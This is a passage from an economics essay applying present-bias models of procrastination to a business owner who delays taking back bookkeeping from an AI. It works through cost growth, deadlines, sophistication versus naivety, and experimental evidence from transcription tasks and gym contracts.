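### Why a rising cost seldom forces action

The rule can also be written as

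(1 − βδ)cₜ > βδ(v + g·cₜ)

The left side is her relief at not having to do the job today. The right side is the loss from a week's delay, which consists of the lost benefit v and the extra work g·cₜ. Growth in the work required gives her a reason to act now, because delay adds more work, but it also makes today's job bigger and so more tempting to put off.

With these numbers, each extra hour that reclaiming takes adds 0.307 hours to the relief of postponing it and only 0.014 hours to the loss from delay. In the first week, reclaiming takes 20 hours, and she weighs 6.1 hours of relief against a loss of 1.0. A year later it takes 56 hours, and she weighs 17.2 against 1.5. She has more reason to act than before, but she is further from acting because the relief has grown more than the loss.

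A naive person stops postponing only if the cost grows so fast that βδ(1 + g) reaches 1, because then next week's cost is no lower than today's even after she discounts it. The critical growth rate is 1/(βδ) − 1, or 44% a week. Without ordinary discounting, it is 1/β − 1, or 43%. The economist Todd Sarver reaches the same limit in his lecture slides *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (2024), which show that when a job's reward does not depend on when it is done, a naive person waits as long as next period's cost is below today's divided by β. In the film example, β is one half, so the cost of missing a film would have had to double from one Saturday to the next to make the naive person write her report, but it never rose by more than two thirds.

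None of the evidence on fading skill shows the cost growing at anywhere near 43% a week. In the joinery's four-part estimate, the cost grows by 3.4% a week between the third month and the sixth. The steepest weekly rise, 27%, comes just after the fifth month, when the owner's skill drops below her target and the cost goes from 8 hours to about 10.2. Even then she waits, because the left side of the waiting rule is 0.9 hours and the right side is 0.7. The highest rate of forgetting estimated for the Liberty shipyards would raise the hours per ship by only about 10% a month.

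A rising cost does help people whose bias is slight. If the cost grows 2% a week, the β below which the owner never takes back the books falls from about 0.96 to about 0.94, so people with a β between those values take them back.

### Eighty weeks of planning to do it next week

Suppose the joinery's cost starts at 20 hours and rises by 2% a week, with everything else as before. V is 99 hours. The table shows the value of each choice in the week she makes it.

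| Week | Cost that week | Reclaiming now, to her | Reclaiming next week, to her | Reclaiming now, to an unbiased planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 49.3 | 54.5 | 79.0 |
| 26 | 33.5 | 35.8 | 44.9 | 65.5 |
| 52 | 56.0 | 13.3 | 29.0 | 43.0 |
| 63 | 69.6 | −0.3 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| 79 | 95.6 | −26.3 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 80 | 97.5 | −28.2 | −0.3 | 1.5 |

An unbiased planner reclaims the books in week 0 and gains 79 hours. The naive owner plans to reclaim them the following week, and makes the same plan every week for a year and a half. She always picks the next week because she expects her future self to think like the planner, who would not let the cost grow further.

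From week 63, she would rather never do the job than do it today. But she still plans to do it next week, because she counts next week's effort at only 0.7 of its real size. O'Donoghue and Rabin define procrastination as putting off a job that a person would rather do now than never, so by their definition she has stopped procrastinating. She doesn't notice this, and for another 17 weeks she keeps planning to do the job the following week.

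In week 80 she drops the plan, because by the following week reclaiming the books would take 99.5 hours and bring gains worth only 99. An accountant who visited the joinery in week 81 would agree that reclaiming them was not worth it, and could not tell from that week's figures that it had once been worth 79 hours.

The loss builds up over many weeks. By the planner's reckoning, a naive person loses 71 minutes by delaying the first week, compared with 47 when the cost of reclaiming is constant. She loses a little more with each later week. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove a general version of this in their 1999 article. If the costs and rewards of a job have an upper limit, a very slight present bias can still do a naive person about as much harm as the limits allow, because she repeats a small mistake many times.

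With a better AI, the owner would give up on reclaiming control sooner. If the AI cut her benefit of control from 1 hour a week to 0.4 at the start, V would be 39.6 hours, and she would give up in week 34.

### Costs that level off, fall or jump

A cost that comes mainly from lost skill has a ceiling, which is about 58 hours in the joinery's four-part estimate. This is well below V, so the owner never drops the plan. In year ten, she would still intend to take the books back the following week. If the office assistant has left by then, the ceiling is about 73 hours. She would then rather never do the job than do it today, but she would still plan to do it later because the ceiling is below 99 hours.

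One benefit of the rising cost is that it makes the owner more willing to take a small step, spending an hour learning to check a sample of the AI's entries. In the constant-cost case, the prospect of a full return kept her from doing this. As the cost of a full return rises, the small step looks better by comparison. If the cost rises 2% a week and she can do only one of the two, she takes the small step in week 46. By then, the full return is worth too little more than the small step to justify waiting for it.

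Reclaiming control can also get quicker, for instance if better software makes old records easier to read. Suppose the job takes 20 hours now and shrinks by 2% a week. The unbiased planner still acts at once, because a week's benefit is worth more to him than the time he would save by waiting a week. The naive owner, who never acts when the job keeps growing, does act in this case. She waits 111 weeks, until the job has shrunk to about 2.2 hours.

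A sudden jump in cost that she can see coming may work as a deadline. In the last week before the jump, she acts if next week's cost will be more than cₜ/(βδ) − v. In the four-part estimate, the cost is about 45 hours in week 59 and rises to about 60 a week later, when the assistant leaves. She still waits, because the cost would have to reach 64. If reconstructing what the assistant knew took 20 hours instead of 15, she would act, but only in the assistant's final week and not when the assistant gave notice. The model leaves out the fact that 45 hours of work will not fit into one week.

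A strict deadline is a jump to a cost that nobody would accept, for example because the old accounting program shuts down and its records are lost. In the last week before it, she chooses between now and never, so she acts if cₜ is below βV, or 69.3 hours. Hyndman and Bisin (2021), in *Procrastination, Self-Imposed Deadlines and Other Commitment Devices*, find the same behaviour in a more elaborate model, where the cost varies randomly. Their naive person waits until the last possible moment and then does the task only if the cost is not too high.

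When reclaiming takes longer the more she delays, the date of the deadline matters a great deal. If the hours needed to reclaim the joinery's books rise by 2% a week and the program shuts down after week 12, she spends 25 hours reclaiming them, and the outcome is worth 65 hours from the planner's point of view in week 0. If it shuts down after week 52, she spends 56 hours and the outcome is worth 25. If it shuts down after week 70, she lets the date pass without reclaiming the books.

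Hyndman and Bisin show that a naive person never sets herself a deadline, because she believes she will act later without one. The deadline has to come from a bank, a regulator, a software maker or an employee who leaves.

### When the task comes back regardless

The owner in the 80-week example can always give up on reclaiming, so she never loses more than the 79 hours she failed to gain. Some people have no such choice, as AccComp's accountants found when their managers removed the program. They have to make the full effort of reclaiming, which has grown unnoticed while they relied on the program.

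Kleinberg and Oren study this case with a map of points joined by arrows. Each point is a stage on the way to a goal, and each arrow has a cost. From her current point, a present-biased person finds the route to the goal with the lowest total cost, counting the next arrow in full and the later ones at β times their cost. She follows the first arrow on that route, then works out the route again from the next point.

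To show how bad this can get, they draw a chain of days. Each day has one arrow to the next day, with cost 0, and another straight to the goal, with a cost that starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 1 + g every day. If 1 + g is below 1/β, going to the goal tomorrow always looks less costly than going today, so she waits until the chain ends and then has to go to the goal. After n days of waiting, her cost is (1 + g)ⁿ, compared with 1 on the first day.

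Because the cost compounds each week, postponing can multiply it many times over when g is large. With β = 0.7, a cost that grows by 40% a week still grows too slowly to prompt a naive person to act, and after ten weeks it is 29 times its starting value. At 2% a week, it takes 80 weeks to reach five times. The cost of regaining lost skill also has a ceiling, and the joinery's would never rise above about three times its initial 20 hours. The warning about "exponential" growth therefore applies to costs with no natural limit, such as those that follow from an AI that keeps improving.

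Kleinberg and Oren also prove that a present-biased person's total cost can be exponentially higher than that of the cheapest route only if the map contains a long chain of days like this one, on which she could have gone to the goal but moved on instead. Someone who wants to protect an organisation against very large reclaiming costs can therefore look for long periods in which it may act at any time but never has to.

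Waiting adds no work in their chain, but it does in an example from *Inconsistent Planning* (Dementiev, Fomin and Ignatiev, 2021). A researcher has to write reviews by Friday, which takes 6 hours. Each day he can instead spend 3 hours on a distraction, the first being to look up who has cited him. With β at one half, the distraction plus tomorrow's reviews feels like 3 + 3 hours, the same as writing the reviews now. If he gives in every day from Monday to Thursday, he spends 18 hours in total, 12 of them on distractions.

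Here the loss from waiting comes the same day, whereas in the joinery it comes a week later and the owner discounts it. If she instead felt the lack of control at once, as an hour of annoyance each week the AI kept the books, her limit would rise from 2.4 hours to 3.4. She would still put off a 20-hour job.

### Retraining that people begin and abandon

The calculations so far treat reclaiming as one block of effort, but in practice the owner would spread it over several weeks and might stop halfway. Kleinberg and Oren show how this can happen, using a goal that takes two steps. The first step takes 1 unit of effort, the second takes 4, the reward at the end is worth 7, and β is one half.

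Suppose each unit stands for ten hours. At the start, she faces 10 hours of work now, 40 hours later that feel like 20, and a reward of 70 that feels like 35. The work feels like 30 hours in total, less than the reward, so she begins. After the first step, she faces the 40 hours now, and the reward still feels like 35, so she gives up, having spent ten hours and gained nothing. If the hard step had come first, the job would have felt like 45 hours against a reward of 35, so she would never have started and would not have lost the ten hours.

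A naive person can also leave a job half done. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* (2002), she finishes the first step and still thinks the second worthwhile, but always plans to do it in the next period. They show that a very patient naive person (δ close to 1) completes a step only if it takes less effort than βv/(1 − β), which is 2.3 hours when β = 0.7 and v = 1 hour a week. If the first step is below this limit and the second above it, she starts the job and never finishes. They add that there is in principle no limit to the effort a person can waste this way.

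People may even divide up their work in a way that leads them to postpone it forever. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a project that takes 12 hours, with a limit of 8 hours a day. A naive person wants to leave as much as possible for later, so she does 4 hours on the first day and leaves 8. Suppose each day without the finished work is as bad for her as 3 hours of work, and β is 0.7. She will then keep putting off any step longer than 7 hours. She would have finished if she had done 6 hours on each of two days, but she never does the remaining 8.

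The same result suggests that dividing the work into short sessions could help. If the joinery's 20 hours were divided into nine equal sessions, each would take just under 2.3 hours, and a very patient owner would do one every week until she finished. With the joinery's δ of 0.99, she would need about thirteen sessions of an hour and a half, because the benefit then comes later than in the one-week version. Nobody has tested whether people reclaim tasks more often when they can do it in small pieces. Some of the work also cannot be divided, since the owner can relearn the software in short sessions but cannot hand over a tenth of the tax return.

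An intermediate deadline can also help. In another of Kleinberg and Oren's examples, a student has three weeks to complete two projects. A week with no project costs her 1, a week with one costs 4, and a week with both costs 9. The reward for passing is 16, and β is again one half. She does nothing in the first week, planning to do one project in each of the others. In the second week, she prefers to leave both for the third. In the third week, the cost of 9 exceeds the reward, which she discounts to 8, so she drops the course. If the instructor requires one project by the end of the second week, she passes. A tax adviser could help the owner in the same way by insisting on seeing one month of hand-kept books by a certain date.

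Whether she is more likely to quit halfway or never begin depends on which part of the retraining is hardest. Under the law of forgetting and relearning, the early weeks are hardest because she has the least skill and loses the most output, so starting is difficult but few people who start will quit. The risk of quitting comes from difficulties that appear late, like the missing allocations that AccComp's accountants discovered only when the tax agency asked about them.

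The skill regained in an abandoned attempt is also lost again. Suppose the owner has left the books with the AI for a year, so her skill has fallen to 0.35, and then practises for five weeks. At the earlier rates, this raises her skill to 0.61. If she then stops, it is back at 0.35 27 weeks later.

### How much depends on the length of a period

These results depend on how often a person can act, because they compare acting in this period with acting in the next. The critical growth rate is 43% per period, however long the period is. A cost that rises by 2% a week rises by 180% a year, so a person who could reclaim a task on only one day a year would do so at the first chance.

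For the joinery, a much shorter gap is enough. In week 0, with the cost growing by 2%, the owner would rather wait up to seven weeks than begin now, but she would not wait eight. (With a constant cost, she would wait up to eleven.) Suppose the firm takes on this kind of work only at quarterly reviews, so anything she doesn't begin at one review has to wait thirteen weeks for the next. She then reclaims the books at the first review, even though her β is still 0.7 and she is as naive as before.

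This remedy becomes less effective over time because the harder the job gets, the longer she is willing to put it off. If the firm holds its first quarterly review after 26 weeks, she still does the job then. If it holds the first one after 39 weeks, she puts the job off until the next review. After 52 weeks, she would accept a wait of fifteen weeks.

A naive person procrastinates more when she decides more often. Suppose she decides afresh every morning and her bias is tiny, with β = 0.99. The same growth of 2% a week is then less than 0.3% a day, and she puts off any job of more than about 16 hours, including this one. Hyndman and Bisin let the length of the "present" shrink towards zero. In that limit, a naive person without a deadline never does the task unless it takes no effort, even though the effort required in their model varies by chance and is sometimes very low. The waiting rule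 also implies that she never acts in this limit if the effort required rises smoothly, however fast, because it hardly changes from one moment to the next. Only a sudden jump would make her act.

Nobody reconsiders bookkeeping at every moment, so the limit describes a tendency rather than predicting what people will do. O'Donoghue and Rabin call endless delay an artefact of their simple model, because in real life an outside deadline may end the delay, or a person may learn from her failed plans.

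The model also gives the owner the same β every week, although people have better and worse weeks. This assumption may matter more than any other in the model. According to Dementiev and colleagues, later work has extended Kleinberg and Oren's model to a present bias that changes at random from step to step, and found that the worst-case cost can be modest or exponential, depending on how the bias varies.

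Under the waiting rule, the owner reclaims the books in any week when her β is at least cₜ/(δ(cₜ₊₁ + v)). This threshold rises with the cost, from 0.944 in week 0 to 0.962 after half a year and 0.973 after a year. If her β is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1, she has an 11% chance of acting in the first week and a 5% chance in a given week one year later. The probability that she is still putting the job off after a year is under 2%. But if her β only varies between 0.6 and 0.8, it never reaches the threshold, and the 80 weeks pass as before.

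## Do people who foresee their procrastination reclaim early or give up?

Every week for 80 weeks, the naive owner of the joinery plans to take back the books the following week. A sophisticated owner knows that she wouldn't keep to such a plan, so she works out when she would actually act. She then reclaims the books within a few weeks if she starts thinking about it early, but gives up immediately if she starts late. As before, the cost is 20 hours in week 0 and rises by 2% a week, β is 0.7, δ is 0.99 and V is 99 hours.

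### Working back from the last possible week

She prefers reclaiming the books now to never reclaiming them as long as cₜ is no more than βV, or 69.3 hours. This is 68.3 hours in week 62 and 69.6 in week 63. If the AI still has the books in week 62, she knows that she won't take them back later, so she compares reclaiming them now with never reclaiming them. Reclaiming them now is worth 69.3 − 68.3 = 1.0 hour to her and never reclaiming them is worth nothing, so she takes them back.

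In week 61 she can therefore count on the job getting done a week later, and she waits. The same is true of the weeks before it, until the wait becomes too long. In week 48, when the job takes 51.7 hours, her two choices are worth

acting now: 69.3 − 51.7 = 17.6 hours

waiting 14 weeks: 0.7 × 0.99¹⁴ × (99 − 68.3) = 18.7 hours

and she waits. In week 47, when it takes 50.7 hours, they are worth

acting now: 69.3 − 50.7 = 18.6 hours

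waiting 15 weeks: 0.7 × 0.99¹⁵ × (99 − 68.3) = 18.5 hours

and she acts. In the weeks before week 47, she can count on week 47 in the same way, and repeating the calculation leads back to the start.

| Week | Cost that week | Acting now, to her | Waiting for the next week in which she would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 68.3 | 1.0 | 0 (never) |
| 47 | 50.7 | 18.6 | 18.5 (week 62) |
| 34 | 39.2 | 30.1 | 29.7 (week 47) |
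| 23 | 31.5 | 37.8 | 37.5 (week 34) |
| 13 | 25.9 | 43.4 | 42.7 (week 23) |
| 4 | 21.6 | 47.7 | 46.8 (week 13) |
| 0 | 20.0 | 49.3 | 52.0 (week 4) |

She leaves the books with the AI for four weeks and then takes them back, which takes 21.6 hours. She acts in week 4 because, as the later weeks in the table show, she would otherwise wait until week 13. The planner in week 0 values this at 74.3 hours, 4.7 less than acting at once, while the naive owner loses all 79 hours.

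A slightly different β would change the exact weeks, because her preference in week 5 for waiting until week 13 over acting at once is worth only about one minute of her time. If she first thought about the matter in week 5, she would wait eight weeks and spend 25.9 hours. But in week 0 she would rather start at once than wait more than seven weeks, so she reclaims the books within two months whatever the exact dates.

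Sarver gives an example in which the cost rises by half each period, β is one half, and the job has a deadline. A sophisticated person acts in the second period if the number of periods is even, and in the first if it is odd. Sarver calls this potentially unrealistic and attributes it partly to reasoning backwards, which gives implausible answers in some other games too, and partly to the lack of uncertainty in the example. He notes that Carroll and colleagues obtained more intuitive results in 2009 by adding uncertainty and removing the deadline. In their version, the person follows the same threshold rule in every period.

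The method also works with the joinery's four-part estimate, in which the hours needed to take back the books jump when the office assistant leaves in week 60. A sophisticated owner who first considers taking them back 13 weeks after delegating them, when the job takes 20 hours, does it five weeks later, when it takes 25. The naive owner lets the assistant's last week pass, but the sophisticated owner would act then if she still hadn't done so, and her earlier dates are worked out backward from that week.

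### When the job is already too big

Suppose an AI has kept a business's books for years, and the owner would need 80 hours to take them back. An unbiased owner would do it, because the gains are worth 99 hours of work. A naive owner would plan to do it next week. A sophisticated owner would give up immediately, because she would spend at most 69.3 hours on the job today and knows it will take even longer later. She would do the same whenever the job initially takes between 69.3 and 99 hours.

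The AI keeps the books in both cases, so the sophisticated owner's foresight only stops her from making plans she won't carry out. She may still wish that somebody would force her to reclaim the books. In week 63, reclaiming them the following week is worth 19.4 hours to her, but she knows she would back out, so she would give up a lot for a contract that bound her to do it.

Giving up here isn't procrastination by O'Donoghue and Rabin's definition. They also regard the loss as small, because it is no more than a single decision to favour the present can cause, which is (1 − β)/β times the effort the task takes, or 43% when β = 0.7. At the lower edge of the range, the owner who gives up on a 69.3-hour job loses 29.7 hours by the planner's reckoning. The naive owner who never does a 20-hour job loses four times the hours it would have taken her.

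### Learning too late

After enough broken promises, a naive owner may notice that she never does what she plans. If she notices in week 30, she reclaims the books in week 34 and spends 39.2 hours on them. If she notices in week 48, she puts off reclaiming them until week 62 and spends 68.3 hours. If she notices after week 62, she gives up.

If the cost stayed constant, an owner who learned from her failed plans would do the job no matter when she learned. When the cost rises, she does it only if she learns while the job is still small enough, and after that she drops the plan. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that people learn slowly and don't apply the lesson from one situation to another. An owner who needs 63 weeks of failed plans to recognise the pattern does so one week after the last point at which she would still do the job.

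### When the cost stays the same

If the job always takes 20 hours, there is no last week to work back from. The sophisticated owner then acts only if she would otherwise wait at least twelve weeks. A plan to act every twelfth week meets this condition, whether the first such week is week 0, week 11 or any week in between. That makes twelve consistent plans, and her preferences give no reason to choose one over another.

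O'Donoghue and Rabin narrow the choice by imagining an end date in the very distant future. But then she may do the task in the first period if there are 1,007 periods and in the second if there are 1,008. They also describe a version in which she decides at random each period whether to do it. With the joinery's figures, she would have about an 8% chance of reclaiming the books each week, and the average delay would be eleven weeks.

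Sarver describes a trap that arises when a person has several consistent plans. In week 0 she relies on the plan to act in week 1, but in week 1 she switches to the plan to act in week 2. If she keeps switching, she puts the task off forever, even though each plan is consistent and she knows her β exactly. O'Donoghue and Rabin exclude this by assuming that a person's expectations for a given date don't change as the date approaches. That assumption matters less when the cost rises, because the last week in which acting is worthwhile leaves her only one consistent plan.

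The problem returns if the time needed for the job levels off. In the four-part estimate, it levels off at 58 hours if the assistant stays, so the owner never gives up, but she is willing to wait up to 92 weeks to do a 58-hour job. If the assistant has left, it levels off at 73 hours, and she gives up after week 119.

### Expecting to hand the task back

So far the owner has kept the books once she has taken them back. If she doubts that she would, this can also lead her to give up. Suppose she expects to keep them for n weeks before she lets the AI have them again. Reclaiming is then worth the effort only if

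βV(1 − δⁿ) ≥ c

When the job takes 20 hours (c = 20), she will start only if she expects to keep the books for at least 34 weeks, while an unbiased planner needs only 23. Her minimum rises to 57 weeks when the job takes 30 hours, and to about two and a half years when it takes 50.7, as it does in week 47. If she expects the same risk of relapse every week, she won't start the 20-hour job once that risk exceeds about 2.5%, whereas the planner would accept up to about 4%.

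She has good reason to expect a relapse, because the weekly bookkeeping also requires work now for a benefit later. Suppose it takes three hours every Friday and is worth four hours to her the following week, which makes v one hour. On a Friday, next week's benefit feels like 0.7 × 0.99 × 4 = 2.8 hours, less than the three hours of work. If she expects to let the AI do the books from next week anyway, she will let it do them today. If she foresees this, she won't spend 20 hours taking them back.

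If she instead believes that one skipped Friday would end the effort, three hours of work protect all her future gains, which are worth 69.3 hours to her, so she does the books. Both this belief and the earlier one are self-confirming.

*Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) studies the same tension in people who use harmful products. In its model, each use lowers a person's later well-being and makes abstaining more painful. Delegating a task is similar in that each week without practice makes the next week of manual work harder.

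Suppose one use gives 1.5 units of pleasure now and causes 2 units of harm in the next period, plus 2 units of craving if the person then abstains. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99, a naive person expects to abstain next period, so she counts both the harm and the craving, about 2.8 units after discounting, and doesn't start. A sophisticated person who expects to keep using counts only the harm, about 1.4 units, and starts. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this the pessimism effect and describe such a person as seeing her addiction as inevitable.

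The incentive effect works in the other direction, because a person may abstain today to make abstaining later easier. In the basic model, this effect grows stronger the more addicted someone is. As a result, sophisticated people are more likely than naive people to develop a harmful addiction, but also more likely to quit an established one. Reclaiming a task is more like quitting an addiction than developing one, which suggests that foresight would usually help.

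Gruber and Kőszegi also compared naive and sophisticated consumers of addictive goods. According to O'Donoghue and Rabin, Gruber and Kőszegi's main theoretical results concern the cigarette tax that would best offset overuse. A similar charge on each week of delegation would help the joinery's owner on Fridays, but somebody else would have to impose it.

O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that under realistic conditions self-control problems plausibly lead to severely harmful addictions only if people are at least partly unaware of them. Their conclusion relies on the observation that temptation tends to be strongest in youth, so someone who expects to lose the desire has a reason to hold out until then. An owner who expects AI to keep improving expects the temptation to hand the books back to grow instead. Her threat to herself that one skipped Friday would ruin everything is also rather weak,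 because at the rates assumed earlier she loses only 2% of her skill in a week off.

### Knowing about part of the bias

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) call a person partially naive if she knows she will be present-biased in future but underestimates how strongly. β̂ is the present bias she expects to have. Suppose the owner's real β is 0.7 but her β̂ is 0.8. She then thinks she would reclaim the books if it took no more than 0.8 × 99 = 79.2 hours, so she puts the last date she would do it at week 69 instead of week 62.

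In week 0 she expects to do the job in week 4. In week 4 she expects to do it in week 9 if she waits, and a five-week delay seems acceptable. In week 9 she puts it off to week 14, then to weeks 20, 26, 33, 41, 49, 58 and 69. By week 69 the job takes 78.4 hours, and she gives up. Although she recognised two thirds of her bias, she gives up only eleven weeks earlier than the fully naive owner.

A much smaller mistake is enough to cause trouble.

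| What she believes her β will be | When she reclaims the books | Hours it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | week 5 | 22.1 |
| 0.70 (correct) | week 4 | 21.6 |
| 0.71 | week 24 | 32.2 |
| 0.72 | never | – |
| 0.80 | never | – |
| 1.00 (fully naive) | never | – |

With a constant cost of 20 hours, she never acts if she believes her β is above about 0.708, because she delays whenever she expects her next attempt to come even slightly sooner than the longest delay she would accept. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that any underestimate of the bias leads to endless delay in some situations. In any given situation, though, a small enough mistake does no harm, and in the joinery example it has to be very small.

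Foresight can help even though nobody knows her own β to two decimal places, because the table shows that overestimating the bias does little harm. An owner who believes her β is 0.6 acts only a week later than one who has it right. In the model, the owner is completely certain of her mistaken belief. O'Donoghue and Rabin doubt that a more tentative belief would change their results much, but they haven't worked out that case.

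### When the task has to come back

Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, find the same asymmetry in a much wider range of tasks. On Kleinberg and Oren's map of stages and arrows, a sophisticated person who has to reach the goal never incurs more than 1/β times the lowest possible cost, however long and complicated the map is. With β = 0.7, the limit is about 1.43 times the lowest cost.

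The proof works backwards from the goal. Suppose the lowest-cost route from her current stage has a first step of cost x and later steps of total cost R, and that the bound already holds for all later stages. If she takes that first step, her remaining cost will be at most R/β, so the step feels as if it costs at most x + β(R/β) = x + R. The route she chooses must feel no more costly than that. Since a route always feels at least β times as costly as it is, the true cost of her route is at most (x + R)/β.

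Suppose the joinery's owner has to take back the books eventually, and leave out ordinary discounting and the weekly benefit. An owner who foresees her procrastination then waits only as long as the job would take less than 1/β times the hours it takes today. If those hours rise by 2% a week, she delays for at most 18 weeks and spends at most 28.6 hours. A naive owner who is forced to take back the books in week 80 spends 97.5 hours. But an owner can only plan this way if she knows that the task will come back. The accountants at AccComp, whose managers removed their program, had no reason to plan for that.

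Kleinberg and colleagues also study people who misjudge their bias. A person who overestimates it has a cost at most 1/β̂ times the least possible, but one who underestimates it can do as badly as a fully naive person.

They show that when a person is free to quit, a reward of at least 1/β times the least cost is always enough to get her to the goal. This generalizes the joinery's limit of 69.3 hours. They also show that a sophisticated person never begins something that she will abandon. In the earlier example of an easy step followed by a hard one, the naive owner wasted ten hours, but the sophisticated owner sees that she would quit halfway and doesn't begin.

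A larger reward can even stop her from starting. In one of their examples, the first step costs 3, and the second costs 3 if she does it straight away or 5 if she puts it off. Here β is one half. If the reward is 9, she knows that she would abandon the second step if she postponed it, so she would do it promptly, and the job is just worth starting. If the reward is 10, she would no longer give up after postponing the second step, so she would postpone it. At the start, the job then feels like it costs 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 and the reward feels like 5, so she never begins. If the reward is 11, she starts.

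Foresight doesn't always lower the cost either. In another of their examples, a sophisticated person avoids a route because she knows she would stray from it later, and takes one that costs nearly 1/β times as much. A naive person takes the first route and does stray from it, but her total cost is still lower.

### Practising every few weeks

An owner who is happy to leave the books with the AI for now could make them easier to take back later by doing them by hand one week in four. By the four-part estimate, taking them back would then never require more than about 31 hours, or 46 if the assistant leaves. Both are well below the 69.3 hours at which she would give up.

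But practice takes more hours than it saves. At three hours each time, 13 Fridays a year take 39 hours, while this lowers the maximum time she would need to take the books back by only about 27 hours. Practice still makes sense if she learns something useful from each manual week, or if she wants to be sure that she can still take the books back.

She can also put off practising. Postponing a session for a week gives her 0.9 hours of relief. If she had to take back the books soon afterwards, the missed session would add about 40 minutes to the job, and she discounts that time. A naive owner therefore skips the session, intending to practise next Friday, and does the same a week later.

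Suppose the owner's accountant requires 13 sessions a year. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that when people have to do something unpleasant several times, naive people are never ahead of an unbiased planner and often fall behind. If every session is equally unpleasant, she leaves all 13 until the last 13 weeks. By then her skill has fallen to 0.46, but under the law of forgetting and relearning, the sessions bring it back to 0.85 by the end of the year, higher than if she had spread them out. That may be fine for a bookkeeper, but a pilot might need the skill in the middle of the year.

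They find no general result for sophisticated people, who are aware of their bias. This awareness can make them put off a repeated chore more or less than naive people do, depending on how one session affects the next. So an owner who fully understands her bias might still not practise regularly. Airlines avoid the problem by putting simulator sessions on pilots' rosters, so pilots can't put them off.

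### Can people reason like this?

To find the right week, the owner has to estimate how long the job would take more than a year from now and how she would feel about it then, and work back through six dates. She may get this wrong even if she knows her β. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) argue in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* that people exaggerate how much their future preferences will resemble their present ones. An owner who still finds bookkeeping easy may not foresee how tedious it will seem after a year without it. If she assumes that the job will always take 20 hours, she has no last date from which to work out when to act.

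She can do better with much simpler reasoning, by telling herself that if she doesn't take back the books now, she never will. She then compares 49.3 hours with nothing and reclaims them in week 0, which takes 20 hours. The unbiased planner would do the same, and the owner who works everything out acts four weeks later. To apply this rule, she needs to know only how many hours the job would take today and whether it is worth that to her today. The rule would lead her to act in any week up to week 62.

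The rule's weakness is that it makes people act when they should wait. If new accounting software is due in four weeks and will cut the job from 20 hours to 10, the planner waits, while an owner who follows the rule spends 20 hours now.

People who fully foresee their procrastination can make the same mistake. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. On Friday she would miss a basketball game worth 3, on Saturday college football worth 8 and on Sunday professional football worth 13. The paper is worth 12 if she writes it on Friday night and 18 if she spends all of Saturday or Sunday on it. Without present bias, she would write it on Saturday. If her β is one half and she foresees her own bias, she knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday, so she writes a worse paper on Friday night.

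## Do people foresee that they will keep putting it off?

The joinery's owner, whose β is 0.70, reclaims the books after four weeks if she knows this, but never reclaims them if she believes her β is 0.72. So how well people know their own bias matters at least as much as how strong it is. Economists have measured both, mostly by paying people to do dull work and by studying gym memberships.

### Dull work over seven weeks

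The most direct measurement comes from Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*. Over seven weeks, 100 people chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, sometimes immediately and sometimes on a later date. They chose 10% to 12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which gives an estimated β of 0.83. (The two numbers differ because β also depends on how quickly extra tasks become tiresome.)

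The participants also predicted how much work they would choose when the day came. According to an abstract of the experiment on Rabin's website, they understood only 9% to 18% of their present bias. The published version gives 10% to 24%, as quoted in a later paper on student deadlines. By either estimate, they expected to weigh the future at between 0.96 and 0.98, instead of the actual 0.83.

So little self-knowledge would hardly help the joinery's owner. Suppose her β is 0.83 and the job takes 20 hours at first and grows by 2% a week. If she is fully naive, she gives up in week 80, as she did with a β of 0.7. If she understands between 9% and 24% of her bias, she gives up in week 78 or 79. The milder bias only raises the longest job she would do at once, from about 2.4 hours to 5.1.

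Even that probably understates how much she puts off, because the experiment compared work done immediately with work on later dates, so its "present" lasted a day at most. If she reconsiders every morning with a β of 0.83, she puts off any job longer than about 42 minutes.

Augenblick and Rabin also found that people asked just after a round of tasks wanted to do 4% to 12% fewer tasks than people asked just before one. This is the projection bias described earlier. An owner who has not touched the accounts for a year makes her plans while rested, so she probably overestimates how willing she will be to work on them.

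### Gym members who put off cancelling

A transcription task takes minutes, and the participants knew they were in a study. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) uses records of every visit by 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over three years. Many members had a monthly contract that renewed automatically until they cancelled in person or by letter. Cancelling resembles reclaiming a task because it takes a little effort now and brings a small saving every month afterwards.

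On average, 2.31 full months passed between a gym member's last visit and the end of the contract, and a fifth of members took at least four months. Members paid an average of $187 in fees during that gap. DellaVigna and Malmendier think avoiding the effort of cancelling was worth less than $15, so members paid more than twelve times that to put it off. Their sample includes only members who had paid no joining fee, because those members had little reason to keep the contract in case they came back.

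The researchers calculated how long each type of person would delay if cancelling took effort worth about $15, varying slightly from day to day, and each day of delay lost them $1. A sophisticated member with a β of 0.8 would cancel after about five days, and even one with a β of 0.5 would take less than 15 days. A naive member with a β of 0.7 would take more than 60 days, which matches the records. The same β also correctly predicts the share of members who waited longer than four months.

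The match depends on the assumption that the effort varies only slightly from day to day. If it varied much more, a naive member would soon have an easy day and cancel, and the calculated delays would be too short. If it didn't vary at all, she would never cancel under the waiting rule. So 0.7 fits the data under one plausible description of the chore, and other descriptions would give other values. DellaVigna and Malmendier cite other estimates between 0.5 and 0.8 from people's ordinary behaviour.

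Gym members might also have forgotten about the contract. DellaVigna and Malmendier reply that people who know they are forgetful would avoid a contract that renews automatically, yet about nine in ten members chose one. But people may not realize they are forgetful. DellaVigna and Malmendier also concede that members who overestimate their future efficiency would behave the same way even without present bias.

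Better evidence of misprediction comes from a survey of 48 gym users in a Californian shopping centre, who predicted an average of 9.5 visits in the following month. Members of the New England clubs went 4.17 times a month on average. These were different people on opposite coasts, but nearly every subgroup of the New England members averaged fewer than five visits, so the Californians would have had to go unusually often for their predictions to be right.

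### Students who expected to finish

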